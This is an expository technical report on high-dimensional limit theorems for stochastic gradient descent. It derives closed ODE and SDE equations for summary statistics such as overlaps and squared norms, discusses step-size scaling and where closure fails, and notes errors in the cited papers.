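# High-dimensional limit theorems for stochastic gradient descent: equations for a few summary statistics, and how long they hold

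## SGD in high dimension and the idea of tracking a few numbers

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training machine-learning models. A model has adjustable numbers, called weights, and a loss that measures how badly it does on a given example. SGD takes an example, computes the gradient of the loss (the vector of partial derivatives, which points in the direction of steepest increase), moves the weights a small distance the opposite way, and then repeats with another example. The method dates from the 1950s, and mathematicians have long had a good theory of it for models with only a few weights. That theory assumes that the number of weights stays fixed while the steps become tiny, so it poorly describes a model with millions of weights.

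High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD let the number of weights go to infinity and describe a few numbers computed from the weights, rather than each weight individually. Examples are the length of the weight vector and its alignment with a direction that matters for the task. In many models these numbers obey a differential equation that a laptop can solve in seconds.

### Online SGD and the hidden vector

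Write w for the weight vector, d for the number of input coordinates, and L(w; x, y) for the loss on an input x with label y. One step of SGD with step size (or learning rate) δ produces the next weights w⁺:

w⁺ = w − δ ∇L(w; x, y)

In online SGD, each step uses a new, independent example that is never reused, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. The method is also called "streaming" or "one-pass" SGD (Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues, 2023, *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes*). It is an idealization for image classifiers, which train on the same images many times. It is closer to the truth for large language models, whose training uses most inputs only once or twice (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026, *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*).

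The population loss Φ(w) is the average of L over the whole data distribution, that is, the expected loss on an example the model has not seen. Because each example is fresh, the gradient at each step is on average exactly ∇Φ(w). Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, use this to split the update into a useful part and a random part:

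w⁺ = w − δ ∇Φ(w) − δ ξ

Here ξ = ∇L − ∇Φ is the gradient noise. It averages to zero whatever the current weights are. (With a finite data set this would fail from the second pass on, because the weights would already depend on the examples.)

The theory needs a model of the data, and most of it uses a teacher-student problem. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) sets out the simplest version. The teacher is defined by a hidden vector v of length one. The inputs x have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and their labels are y = f(v·x) + ε, where f is a known function and ε is label noise. The student has a weight vector w and tries to recover v from the pairs (x, y), here by running SGD on the loss ½(y − f(w·x))². Setting f(z) = z gives linear regression, and f(z) = z² gives phase retrieval, in which the labels do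 not depend on the sign of v·x. In richer versions, the teacher and student are both small neural networks with several weight vectors each.

This setup is artificial, since real data do not come with a hidden vector, but knowing v lets us measure the student's progress towards it with two numbers, the overlap m = w·v and the squared length ‖w‖². For Gaussian inputs, these numbers also determine the population loss Φ, however large d is, because the loss depends on x only through w·x and v·x, which are jointly Gaussian with variances ‖w‖² and 1 and covariance m.

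### The classical limit, and the price of using it when d is large

Suppose first that d is fixed and δ is very small. One step then hardly moves the weights, and it makes sense to measure time so that visible movement takes about one unit. Rescaled time t is the number of steps times δ. As δ goes to zero, the weights as a function of t converge to gradient flow on the population loss:

dw/dt = −∇Φ(w)

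This is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which gives a quantity's rate of change in terms of its present value, so the starting point determines the whole path. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) credits the "ODE method" behind such results to Ljung and states the comparison over finite time intervals. According to *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (Gheissari and Jagannath, 2025), the fixed-dimension theory is well understood, including how SGD fluctuates around the gradient-flow path.

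Two errors separate SGD from gradient flow. The first comes from taking straight steps along a curved path. *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) shows that each step contributes an error of order δ², so t/δ steps contribute a total error of order δ. The second comes from the gradient noise ξ. The noise terms have zero mean, so they partly cancel, and the mean squared length of their sum is the sum of their mean squared lengths. Each of the t/δ steps adds δ² E‖ξ‖², for a total of tδ E‖ξ‖². This total depends on the dimension d, but with d fixed it also goes to zero with δ.

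E‖ξ‖² is a sum over d coordinates, and in the teacher-student problem each coordinate typically contributes an amount of order one. The accumulated noise is therefore of order tδd, so as d grows it vanishes only if δ is much smaller than 1/d. Choosing δ that small is possible but requires more data, because one unit of rescaled time takes 1/δ fresh examples. With a million coordinates, that is a million examples for δ = 1/d and a billion for δ = d^(−3/2). The classical theorem takes δ to zero with d fixed, which amounts to assuming unlimited data and running time. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, describe the ODE method as designed for fixed dimensions.

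A second obstacle concerns the statement of the theorem rather than its proof. The weights lie in a different space for each d, so the paths for d = 100, 1,000 and 10,000 have no common space in which to converge. In *High-dimensional Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the abstract of a 2023 plenary lecture, Ben Arous asks how one can even state the gradient-flow theorem when the dimension diverges. Summary statistics remove this obstacle because a pair such as (m, ‖w‖²) lies in the plane for every d.

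### What the noise does to a squared length

The interesting step size is δ = c/d, where c is a constant. Collins-Woodfin and colleagues justify this scaling by noting that without it, SGD would degenerate into either pure noise or gradient flow as d increases.

For the squared loss, the gradient is a single number times the input: ∇L = −g x, with g = (y − f(w·x)) f′(w·x). Substituting this in the update and multiplying out the square gives

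‖w⁺‖² = ‖w‖² + 2δ g (w·x) + δ² g² ‖x‖²

The last factor, ‖x‖², is a sum of d squares that average one each, so it is close to d, with a typical error of only about √(2d). The last term is therefore about δ²·d·g². In a fixed dimension one drops it, since δ² is negligible next to δ. But put in δ = c/d, and the middle term is (2c/d) g (w·x) while the last is (c²/d) g². Both are of order 1/d. Averaging over the example and dividing by δ, the amount of rescaled time that one step takes, gives

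d‖w‖²/dt = 2 E[g (w·x)] + c E[g²]

The first term is what gradient flow would give. The second comes from the noise and is never negative, so it can only push the weights outwards. Rangriz, who derives the corresponding equations for a class of functions f, calls the two effects "confinement" and "heating". Only the heating term contains the factor c.

The update for the overlap, m⁺ = m + δ g (v·x), has no squared term, so dm/dt = E[g (v·x)]. This is the same expression as under gradient flow, though its value changes once ‖w‖² has changed. Each step also adds noise to m with variance of order δ², which accumulates to order tc/d over t/δ steps. For d = 10,000 and c = 1, the overlap differs from its predicted value by roughly 0.01 after one unit of time.

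The noise is spread over d directions. Along any one direction fixed in advance, it moves the weights by about √(c/d), which vanishes in the limit. But the sum of the squared movements over all d directions remains about c, and it is nearly the same in every run. This is why a deterministic equation can describe a random algorithm.

### Fixed points, and when an ODE is not enough

Linear regression makes the effect easy to see in numbers. Let R = ‖w − v‖² be the squared distance from the answer and σ² the variance of the label noise. The same algebra gives

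dR/dt = −(2 − c) R + cσ²

whereas gradient flow gives dR/dt = −2R. Take σ = 0 and c = 1. After one unit of time gradient flow has brought R down to 14% of its starting value, but the high-dimensional equation puts it at 37%. For SGD itself with d = 1,000, one can compute the average of R exactly: each step multiplies it by 1 − 2/1,000 + 1,002/1,000,000, and a thousand such steps leave 36.8%. The high-dimensional equation, to the same precision, also gives 36.8%.

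A fixed point of an ODE is a value at which the rate of change is zero. It is stable if solutions that start nearby return to it, and unstable if some of them move away. Without label noise, R = 0 is a fixed point of the equation above for every c. It is stable for c below 2 and unstable for c above 2, where the error grows from any starting point other than v. Gradient flow has no such threshold. With label noise and c below 2, the stable fixed point moves to R = cσ²/(2 − c), so training at a constant step size stalls at a positive distance from v.

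Unstable fixed points cause a difficulty that no ODE can resolve. A solution that starts exactly on one stays there for ever, but SGD keeps receiving small random kicks and may drift off. This is a common situation, because a random start in high dimension has an overlap with v of order 1/√d, which tends to zero, and Arnaboldi and colleagues note that zero overlap is often a fixed point. To describe the departure one needs a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

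du = h(u) dt + s(u) dB

The first term is the drift, as in an ODE. In the second, B is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent and Gaussian, with variance equal to the interval's length. The function s sets the strength of the noise. Here u would be an overlap multiplied by √d, so that the noise does not vanish as d grows.

### Two clocks

Results in this field use one of two measures of training time, and confusing them gives answers that are wrong by a factor of d or c. The first is the number of steps, which in online SGD is also the number of examples. The second is rescaled time t, the number of steps multiplied by δ. At the critical step size δ = c/d, one unit of t is d/c steps. Physicists often use a variant of the first measure, α, which is the number of steps divided by d, so t = cα at this step size.

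For example, *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with d = 784 and a learning rate that corresponds to c = 0.2. The step size is 0.2/784, or about 0.00026, so one unit of t is 3,920 steps. One unit of the paper's time variable α is 784 steps, or 0.2 units of t.

### From 1995 to 2022

Physicists derived equations of this kind long before anyone proved them. Saad and Solla's 1995 paper, *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, considers a student network with K hidden units that learns from a teacher with M. Its summary statistics, called order parameters as in statistical physics, are the overlaps of the student's weight vectors with each other and with the teacher's. The learning rate is η/d, so η is the constant written c in this report. The equation for the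 student-student overlaps has a term proportional to η², and dividing by η to change the time variable from α to t turns this term into the heating term above.

They solved the equations for three student units, three teacher units and η = 0.1. The error drops and then stays on a long plateau, where every student unit has about the same overlap with every teacher unit. The plateau is an unstable fixed point. Small asymmetries from the random start grow until each student unit aligns with one teacher unit, and the error then falls towards zero. For small η, the predicted length of the plateau in α is proportional to 1/η, so in rescaled time it does not depend on the learning rate. The student cannot reach the perfect solution if the learning rate exceeds a limit, which is about 5.4/K for large K. Biehl and Schwarze (1995), in *Learning by on-line gradient descent*, found a similar limit for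 a single-layer network, where the error decays exponentially with the number of examples if the learning rate is small enough, but perfect learning is impossible above a critical rate.

Saad and Solla described their equations as exact, but their derivation replaces random increments with their averages without bounding the error. Goldt and colleagues, who call the 1990s derivations heuristic, supplied the missing proof in 2019. For any fixed T, the expected distance between the true order parameters and the ODE solution is at most C(T)/√d over the first T·d steps, where C(T) does not depend on d. The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, a fixed number of hidden units and an activation function that is bounded along with its first two derivatives. This covers the sigmoidal networks of 1995 but excludes the ReLU function max(z, 0), which is unbounded. In the experiment with d = 784, a single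 run of SGD follows the predicted curve closely. At this dimension, for a student and a teacher with four hidden units each, the equations track 26 distinct overlaps instead of the student's 3,136 weights.

A proof for one architecture doesn't cover the next, so each needs its own. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) removed much of this work with a general theorem. The user chooses the statistics, the starting distribution and the step size, and if certain conditions hold, the theorem gives the limiting ODE or SDE. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, and the journal version appeared in *Communications on Pure and Applied Mathematics* in March 2024. The number of statistics must stay fixed as d grows, which restricts the theorem's use for neural networks. In Saad and Solla's approach, the number of overlaps grows with the square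 of the number of hidden units. Zhou and colleagues observe that this limits the approach to narrow networks.

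## Choosing statistics whose evolution closes

An equation for the overlap m is useful only if its right-hand side contains only m and perhaps a few other numbers that have equations of their own. A list of summary statistics closes if the average one-step change of every statistic on the list, and the noise in that change, depend on the weights only through the list. Most lists do not close, so the first step in applying the theory is to find one that does.

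### Growing the list

Let u(w) be the quantity of interest. To second order, one SGD step changes it by

u(w⁺) − u(w) ≈ −δ ∇L·∇u + ½δ² ∇Lᵀ(∇²u)∇L

where ∇²u is the matrix of second derivatives of u. Average this over the fresh example, divide by δ, and look at which functions of w appear. If the list does not determine one of them, add it, compute its own average change, and carry on until nothing new turns up. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* recommends this for problems with no obvious choice of statistics, with the population loss as one possible starting point.

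Phase retrieval, where y = (v·x)² + ε, takes two rounds. The natural quantity to start from is the overlap m. Its rate of change is E[g (v·x)], with g = 2(y − (w·x)²)(w·x). Since v·x and w·x are jointly Gaussian, this is a matter of fourth moments, and it comes to

dm/dt = 6m(1 − q), where q = ‖w‖²

So q has to join the list. The same kind of calculation for q, at step size δ = c/d and with label noise of variance σ², gives

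dq/dt = 4q + 8m² − 12q² + 4c(3q + 12m² − 6q² − 24m²q + 15q³ + σ²q)

The right-hand side is long, but it contains only m and q, so the list is complete.

A list of statistics is incomplete if two weight vectors can agree on every listed statistic while those statistics change at different rates. For example, suppose the list contains only m. The vector w = v/2 and a unit vector at 60 degrees to v both have m = ½. The first has q = ¼, so its overlap grows at rate 2.25, while the overlap of the second does not change.

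The list also depends on which statistic one starts with. In linear regression, dm/dt = 1 − m, so the overlap m closes by itself, as does the squared distance R = ‖w − v‖². Starting with ‖w‖² instead requires adding m. Redundant statistics do no harm, so one can add the population loss to a closed list that determines it and obtain an equation for the loss.

The same steps apply to a larger model. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) train a student whose filter (a small set of weight vectors) acts at each of P positions of the input, with a teacher of the same type. They start with the overlaps between student and teacher weight vectors. The one-step change in these overlaps involves the network's outputs, whose distribution depends on the overlaps among the student's own weight vectors, so they track those too. The change in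 the student-student overlaps has three terms. Two are proportional to the learning rate and come from updating one vector of the pair at a time. The third is proportional to the square of the learning rate, comes from updating both vectors, and contains the inner product of the input features at two positions. Like ‖x‖² in the single-vector case, this inner product stays close to its mean, so one can replace it by the mean, after which no new overlaps appear.

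Even when a system is closed, its right-hand sides may not be explicit. They are averages over a few Gaussian variables and in general have to be computed numerically. Mori and Weber use the error function as their activation because the averages they need, over at most four variables, then have closed forms.

### Why isotropic Gaussian data make this work

In all these examples, the procedure stops because the inputs are isotropic. Their coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, so any rotation leaves their distribution unchanged. Rotating all the vectors in the problem changes their coordinates but not their inner products, so only the inner products should matter.

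Gheissari and Jagannath make this precise for a class they call projective models. Let w₁, …, w_K be the weight vectors that act directly on the input, and let a stand for any remaining weights, such as those of a network's second layer. The loss has the form

L = ψ(w₁·x, …, w_K·x, a; y) + Λ(‖w₁‖² + … + ‖w_K‖²)

The second term is a ridge penalty of strength Λ ≥ 0, which discourages large weights. Fixed vectors v₁, …, v_M determine the label y. In regression, they are the teacher's hidden directions. In classification, they are the centres of the clusters the inputs come from, and y depends on the cluster. The class includes logistic regression and two-layer networks of fixed width.

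Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with independent coordinates of variance one around each centre. Within a cluster, the numbers w_i·x and v_j·x are then jointly Gaussian, as with a single hidden vector. Their covariances are the inner products of the vectors w_i and v_j with one another, and their means are the inner products of these vectors with the cluster's centre. The Gram matrix contains all these inner products. Together with a, it determines the distribution of the loss in any dimension.

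The equations follow from one step of SGD. Write ψ_i for the derivative of ψ with respect to w_i·x. The update is

w_i⁺ = w_i − δ(ψ_i x + 2Λw_i)

Taking the inner product with v_j, averaging and dividing by δ gives the first equation below. For w_i·w_j both vectors move, so each contributes a first-order term, and there is a product of the two updates, δ²ψ_iψ_j‖x‖² plus smaller terms. Split x into its part in the span of the w's and v's and the part orthogonal to that span. The first part has a bounded number of dimensions, so it contributes a negligible amount to the product. The orthogonal part has average squared length close to d, and because x is Gaussian it is independent of ψ_iψ_j. The average of the product is therefore close to δ²d E[ψ_iψ_j], and after division by δ it becomes c E[ψ_iψ_j]. Altogether,

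d(w_i·v_j)/dt = −E[ψ_i (v_j·x)] − 2Λ (w_i·v_j)

d(w_i·w_j)/dt = −E[ψ_i (w_j·x) + ψ_j (w_i·x)] − 4Λ (w_i·w_j) + c E[ψ_iψ_j]

da_j/dt = −E[∂ψ/∂a_j]

Every average here is over K + M Gaussian variables, and also over the clusters if there are any. The means and covariances of these variables are entries of the Gram matrix, so the system closes. For a single weight vector and the squared loss, ψ₁ = −g, and the last term of the second equation is the heating term c E[g²].

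The general formula in Gheissari and Jagannath has two errors in the equation for w_i·w_j, where −c E[ψ_iψ_j] should be +c E[ψ_iψ_j] and −2Λ should be −4Λ. In linear regression, the minus sign would give dR/dt = −(2 + c)R − cσ² for the squared distance R from the true weights. This is negative at R = 0, so label noise would push a squared distance below zero. The paper's own proof has the plus sign. The ridge factor can be checked without the data term, when each step multiplies every weight vector by 1 − 2δΛ. An overlap with a fixed vector is multiplied by that factor, but an overlap between two weight vectors is multiplied by its square, which is about 1 − 4δΛ. The online SGD equations in Fan and Wang (2026), *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models*, have both the plus sign and the doubled ridge factor.

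The same test reveals an error in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*. In one example, estimating a hidden direction with a penalty (α/2)‖w‖², the final equation for the overlap m contains −2αm. The penalty shrinks w at rate α, so the term should be −αm, as in the paper's preceding calculation.

The theorem behind the general formula requires a smooth ψ whose derivatives grow no faster than a polynomial. Sigmoids and smoothed versions of the ReLU qualify. The ReLU does not, because it has a corner at zero, but the 2022 paper treats it directly in two classification problems.

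### How many statistics

The overlaps among the fixed vectors never change, so the unknowns are the KM overlaps between weight vectors and fixed vectors, the K(K + 1)/2 overlaps among the weight vectors (squared lengths included), and the second-layer weights if SGD trains them.

The smallest case has one weight vector and one hidden direction, so it needs two statistics. Two are also enough for the spiked matrix and tensor models, in which each example is a matrix or tensor built from v with Gaussian noise added to every entry. The noise in these models is also unchanged by rotations, though they are not projective models because the examples are not vectors. The 2022 paper uses m and the squared length of the part of w orthogonal to v. This squared length equals ‖w‖² − m², so using it with m is equivalent to using ‖w‖² with m.

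The paper's two classification problems need more summary statistics. In the first, the inputs come from two Gaussian clusters centred at μ and −μ, and a network with two ReLU units has to tell the clusters apart. Both centres lie along the same fixed direction. The second is a Gaussian version of the XOR problem with four clusters. Those centred at μ and −μ have one label, and those centred at ν and −ν, with ν orthogonal to μ, have the other. No flat boundary separates the two labels, so the network needs its hidden layer.

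| Problem | Overlaps with fixed directions | Overlaps among weight vectors | Second-layer weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden direction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Two clusters, two units | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| XOR clusters, K units | 2K | K(K + 1)/2 | K | 4K + K(K − 1)/2 |
| XOR clusters, four units | 8 | 10 | 4 | 22 |

In these problems the noise around each centre has variance 1/λ instead of 1, so the orthogonal part of x has squared length about d/λ, and the heating term has a factor c/λ instead of c. The paper's proof that seven statistics suffice makes a small error by giving the two units independent noise along μ, although both receive the same Gaussian variable x·μ. Seven statistics still suffice, because the coefficients of that variable are the overlaps w₁·μ and w₂·μ, which are already among the seven.

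The architecture can change the number of statistics considerably. In one experiment, Mori and Weber use four input positions, a teacher filter of two weight vectors and a student filter of three. If the student uses the same filter at every position, there are 6 + 6 = 12 statistics. If each position has its own filter, the student has twelve weight vectors and there are 24 + 78 = 102 statistics.

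### The formal conditions

The argument so far has dropped higher-order terms and replaced random quantities with their means. Two conditions in the 2022 theorem justify this. The first, localizability, is a set of bounds that make the neglected terms vanish. The second, asymptotic closability, is the precise statement of the closure requirement.

Both use the gradient noise ξ and its covariance matrix V = E[ξξᵀ]. The bounds have to hold for all weights whose statistics lie in a given bounded region, with a constant C that may depend on the region but not on d. They need not hold uniformly over all weights, which matters for losses like that of phase retrieval, whose gradient grows without limit as w grows. For a matrix, ‖·‖ means the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Localizability requires, for each statistic u on the list:

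- **‖∇²u‖ ≤ Cδ^(−1/2) and ‖∇Φ‖ ≤ C.** The average gradient also enters the second-order term of the expansion, where it contributes at most about δ²‖∇Φ‖²‖∇²u‖. This is of order δ^(3/2) per step. Over t/δ steps it adds up to order √δ, which vanishes.
- **‖∇³u‖ ≤ C and E‖ξ‖⁸ ≤ Cδ⁻⁴.** These control the third-order remainder, again of order δ^(3/2) per step. The eighth moment appears because the proof takes fourth moments of a term that is quadratic in ξ. It also limits the step size: ‖ξ‖ is typically about √d, so the bound allows δ of order 1/d but nothing larger.
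- **E[(ξ·∇u)⁴] ≤ Cδ⁻².** The random first-order change in u is then at most of order √δ per step. The t/δ changes are uncorrelated and add up to order √t, so the limiting path has no jumps.
- **E[⟨∇²u, ξξᵀ − V⟩²] is of smaller order than δ⁻³.** Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The bound ensures that the random part of the second-order term adds no noise to the limit.

For overlaps and squared lengths at δ = c/d, most of this is easy to check. An overlap with a fixed vector is linear, so its second and third derivatives are zero. For ‖w‖², the second-derivative matrix is twice the identity, and the last quantity is at most of order d², well below d³.

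The bounds are harder to satisfy for magnified statistics. To study fluctuations around a fixed point q* one uses √d(‖w‖² − q*), whose second-derivative matrix has norm 2√d. This is the largest order the first bound allows, so any magnification of higher order would break it. The quantity in the last bound is now 4d times the variance of ‖ξ‖². In the spiked matrix model that variance is of order d, and the bound holds. In a projective model with the squared loss, ‖ξ‖² is close to g²d, and g² usually varies by an amount of order one from example to example. The variance is then of order d² and the quantity in the bound is of order d³, the same as δ⁻³, so the bound fails. Gheissari and Jagannath put this quantity at order d² in their proof for magnified statistics, which overlooks the variation of g². The 2022 paper notes that its theorem still holds without this bound if one adds some further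 terms, which it lists, to the noise matrix of the limit.

Asymptotic closability asks for localizability and for two functions of the statistics alone, a vector h and a matrix Σ, such that as d grows

−∇Φ·∇u_i + ½δ⟨V, ∇²u_i⟩ → h_i(u)

δ (∇u_i)ᵀV(∇u_j) → Σ_ij(u)

uniformly over the weights whose statistics lie in any given bounded region. The first line is the average rate of change and the second is the covariance of the noise. Both h and Σ must be locally Lipschitz, meaning that within a bounded region a small change in the statistics changes them at most proportionally. This guarantees that the limiting equation has only one solution from a given start. The word "asymptotic" matters in practice, because at finite d the equations rarely close exactly. In projective models the first line is off by an amount of order 1/d, partly from replacing ‖x‖² by d.

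### Where closure fails

Correlated inputs are the most common obstacle. Take linear regression again, but let the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix C instead of the identity. The population loss now involves R₁ = (w − v)ᵀC(w − v) instead of R. Define R_k in the same way with the k-th power of C, so that R₀ = R. The one-step update gives

dR_k/dt = −2R_{k+1} + c τ_{k+1}(R₁ + σ²)

where τ_k is the trace of Cᵏ (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by d. The equation for R₁ contains R₂, the equation for R₂ contains R₃, and so on. If C is the identity, all the R_k are equal and the chain collapses to the equation for R. If C has p distinct eigenvalues, its p-th power is a combination of lower powers, so p statistics are enough. But realistic covariance matrices have a spread of eigenvalues whose number grows with d, and then no fixed list closes. One way out is to track a function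 in place of a list.

Some correlated inputs still give closed equations. Mori and Weber allow any correlation between the positions of their input, as long as the features within each position are isotropic. Their equations close because the covariance matrix has at most P distinct eigenvalues, where P is the number of positions and stays fixed as the number of features grows.

If a network's width K grows with d, the number of statistics eventually exceeds the theorem's limit. The procedure still stops and adds no new kinds of quantity, but the list gets longer as d increases. The XOR problem has 5,350 statistics when d = 10,000 and K = √d = 100 units. With K = d, it has about half as many statistics as first-layer weights, which is not much of a reduction. Wide networks therefore have to be described by treating their hidden units as a population.

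The penalty can also break closure, even with perfectly isotropic data. Gheissari and Jagannath observe that their arguments carry over to any penalty that depends only on the Gram matrix, for instance one with a different strength for each weight vector. But a penalty that acts on each coordinate separately, such as the sum of the fourth powers of the weights, can prevent the equations from closing. This sum equals 1 for a vector with a single non-zero coordinate equal to 1, and 1/d for a vector whose coordinates all equal 1/√d. Both vectors have length one, and one can choose v so that both have the same overlap with it, yet the penalty's gradient is very different at each. The equation for the overlap Σ v_j w_j then contains a term in Σ v_j w_j³, whose own equation contains Σ v_j w_j⁵, and so on indefinitely.

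SGD with such a penalty still has a high-dimensional limit, which Fan and Wang derive for penalties whose gradient is smooth and grows at most linearly. This condition excludes the fourth power. Their limit is a stochastic equation for a typical coordinate of the weights, with coefficients that depend on the current distribution of that coordinate. The overlaps obey a closed system of ODEs when the penalty is ridge, but for other penalties one has to follow the whole distribution.

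## The limit theorem and the choice of step size

Suppose the statistics u = (u₁, …, u_k) meet the two conditions for closure at a step size δ that may depend on d. If we plot their values after n steps of SGD at time t = nδ and join the points with straight lines, each run produces a continuous random path in k dimensions.

Theorem 2.3 of *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, which is Theorem 2.2 in the NeurIPS version, gives the limit of these paths. If the starting values u(w₀) converge in distribution to a law ν as d grows, the paths converge in distribution to the solution of

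du = h(u) dt + √Σ(u) dB

where u(0) has law ν and B is a k-dimensional Brownian motion. The effective drift h and the effective volatility Σ are the two limits in the definition of asymptotic closability. The drift is easier to take apart when written with two operators, which act on any function u of the weights:

𝒜u = ∇Φ·∇u and ℒu = ½⟨V, ∇²u⟩

The first-order operator 𝒜 contains the population gradient, and the second-order operator ℒ contains the noise covariance V. The function h_i(u) is the limit of (−𝒜 + δℒ)u_i, and Σ_ij(u) is still the limit of δ(∇u_i)ᵀV(∇u_j).

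Convergence in distribution means that the probability of an event such as "the overlap passes ½ before t = 3" approaches its probability under the limit. The convergence holds on each fixed interval 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and the theorem gives no rate.

If Σ = 0, the equation is an ODE, and only the initial condition can be random. If the initial weights have independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/d, the overlap m tends to 0 and ‖w‖² tends to 1, so ν is concentrated at one point and all runs follow the same curve. But a network's initial second-layer weights can stay random in the limit, and different runs then follow different solutions of the same ODE. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) has a lemma for the case Σ = 0, which holds for every T with probability tending to one.

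### How the proof works

The proof follows one statistic u through t/δ steps. Write ∇L = ∇Φ + ξ and expand u(w − δ∇L) in a Taylor series. Some of the terms are predictable, meaning that the current weights determine them before the next example arrives:

δ(−𝒜u + δℒu) + ½δ² ∇Φᵀ(∇²u)∇Φ

Other terms depend on the new example and have mean zero given the past:

−δ ξ·∇u + δ² ∇Φᵀ(∇²u)ξ + ½δ²⟨∇²u, ξξᵀ − V⟩

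A running sum of such terms is a martingale. The remaining terms of the series sum to order √δ over the whole interval, so they vanish as δ → 0.

In a single step, the random part of the change is usually larger than the predictable part. Take linear regression without label noise, with d = 10,000, c = 1 and squared distance R = 1 from the true weights. One step changes R by about −z²/10,000, where z is a standard Gaussian variable. The average change is −0.0001 and its standard deviation is 0.00014. Over many steps, the predictable part grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random part grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. After 10,000 steps, R is near 0.368, with a standard deviation of about 0.005.

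The proof next shows that the paths do not oscillate faster and faster as d grows. The localizability bounds hold only while the statistics stay in a bounded region, so the proof stops each path when it first leaves that region. For the stopped path, the fourth moment of the change between times s and t is at most C(t − s)². The predictable part contributes only a term of order (t − s)⁴. For the martingale, Burkholder's inequality bounds the fourth moment by the second moment of the sum of squared increments, which is of order (t − s)². By Kolmogorov's continuity theorem, the family of paths is therefore tight, so every sequence of dimensions has a subsequence along which the paths converge in distribution to a continuous path.

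It remains to show that all these subsequences have the same limit. Along each of them, the predictable part converges to the integral of h(u), and the martingale converges to a continuous martingale whose accumulated covariance is the integral of Σ(u). Only the term −δ ξ·∇u contributes to this covariance, because localizability makes the other random terms too small. Itô's formula then shows that for every smooth function F that vanishes outside a bounded region,

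F(u(t)) − ∫₀ᵗ (h·∇F + ½⟨Σ, ∇²F⟩)(u(s)) ds

is a martingale. Finding the random paths with this property is known as the martingale problem. If h and √Σ are locally Lipschitz, the solution of the SDE is the only answer, so the whole sequence converges to it. Letting the bounded region grow removes the stopping.

The paper has two misprints here. The term h·∇F has a minus sign that should not be there, and the term in ∇Φᵀ(∇²u)∇Φ lacks a factor δ. The definition of closability requires Σ to be locally Lipschitz, while the proof needs √Σ to be locally Lipschitz. The difference matters only where Σ can approach zero without being identically zero.

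The last step hides a more practical restriction. A locally Lipschitz h does not prevent a solution from reaching infinity in finite time, and the theorem's statement does not exclude this. In phase retrieval with c = 1, no label noise and m = 0, the equation for q = ‖w‖² becomes

dq/dt = 16q − 36q² + 60q³

The right-hand side is positive for every q > 0, and a solution that starts at q = 1 reaches infinity at t ≈ 0.011. The limit can describe SGD only before that time. With c = 0.1, a solution with the same start converges to a fixed point at q ≈ 0.44, so the constant in the step size can determine whether training is stable.

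### Drift, corrector and volatility

In the examples so far, 𝒜u and δℒu each have a limit, f and g respectively, so h = −f + g. The function f is the population drift, and gradient flow on the population loss would give du/dt = −f(u). The function g is the corrector, the deterministic effect of the noise.

Linear regression shows why the corrector can survive when the volatility does not. There ∇Φ = w − v, and the noise covariance is V = (R + σ²)I + (w − v)(w − v)ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and σ² the variance of the label noise. For the statistic R this gives:

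| Part | Formula | Value for R | Limit at δ = c/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population drift, with its sign | −∇Φ·∇R | −2R | −2R |
| Corrector | ½δ⟨V, ∇²R⟩ | δ[d(R + σ²) + R] | c(R + σ²) |
| Volatility | δ(∇R)ᵀV(∇R) | 4δR(2R + σ²) | 0 |

The corrector adds up the noise over all d directions, like the heating term for ‖w‖², whereas the volatility contains only the noise along ∇R.

The same happens in every example in the 2022 paper with the natural statistics. Gheissari and Jagannath give stronger bounds under which the limit is always an ODE. A non-zero Σ at this step size requires a magnified statistic, because multiplying a statistic by √d multiplies its volatility by d.

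### Why there is only one critical order

The formula for f does not contain the step size δ, while those for g and Σ are proportional to it. Suppose the limits f, g and Σ exist for some choice of δ. For any step size of smaller order, f stays the same and g and Σ become zero, so the theorem gives gradient flow. Therefore g or Σ can be non-zero at only one order of δ, which is called critical, and smaller orders are called sub-critical.

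The theorem has no super-critical regime because, with a step size of larger order, a non-zero corrector would grow without limit and no function h would exist. For example, in linear regression with d = 10,000 and δ = 1/√d = 0.01, each step multiplies the average of R by 1.98. Over one unit of t, which is 100 steps, the average grows by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁹.

The critical order is 1/d in the examples so far, but it depends on the problem. In the spiked matrix and tensor models, for instance, it changes if the signal strength varies with d.

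One unit of t costs d/c examples at the critical order and d^(1+s) for the sub-critical choice δ = d^(−1−s) with s > 0. The sub-critical choice buys a lower noise floor. For linear regression with d = 10,000, the equation dR/dt = −(2 − c)R + cσ² gives these costs:

| c | Examples per unit of t | Examples to cut R a hundredfold, without label noise | Noise floor of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 5,263 | 242,000 | 19σ² |
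| 1 | 10,000 | 46,000 | σ² |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 242,000 | 0.053σ² |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 2,310,000 | 0.0050σ² |

The error falls at a rate c(2 − c)/d per example, which is fastest at c = 1. Reducing c from 1 to 0.1 lowers the error floor 19-fold but takes about five times as much data. Raising c above 1 has no benefit, since c = 1.9 is as slow as c = 0.1 and has a floor 361 times higher.

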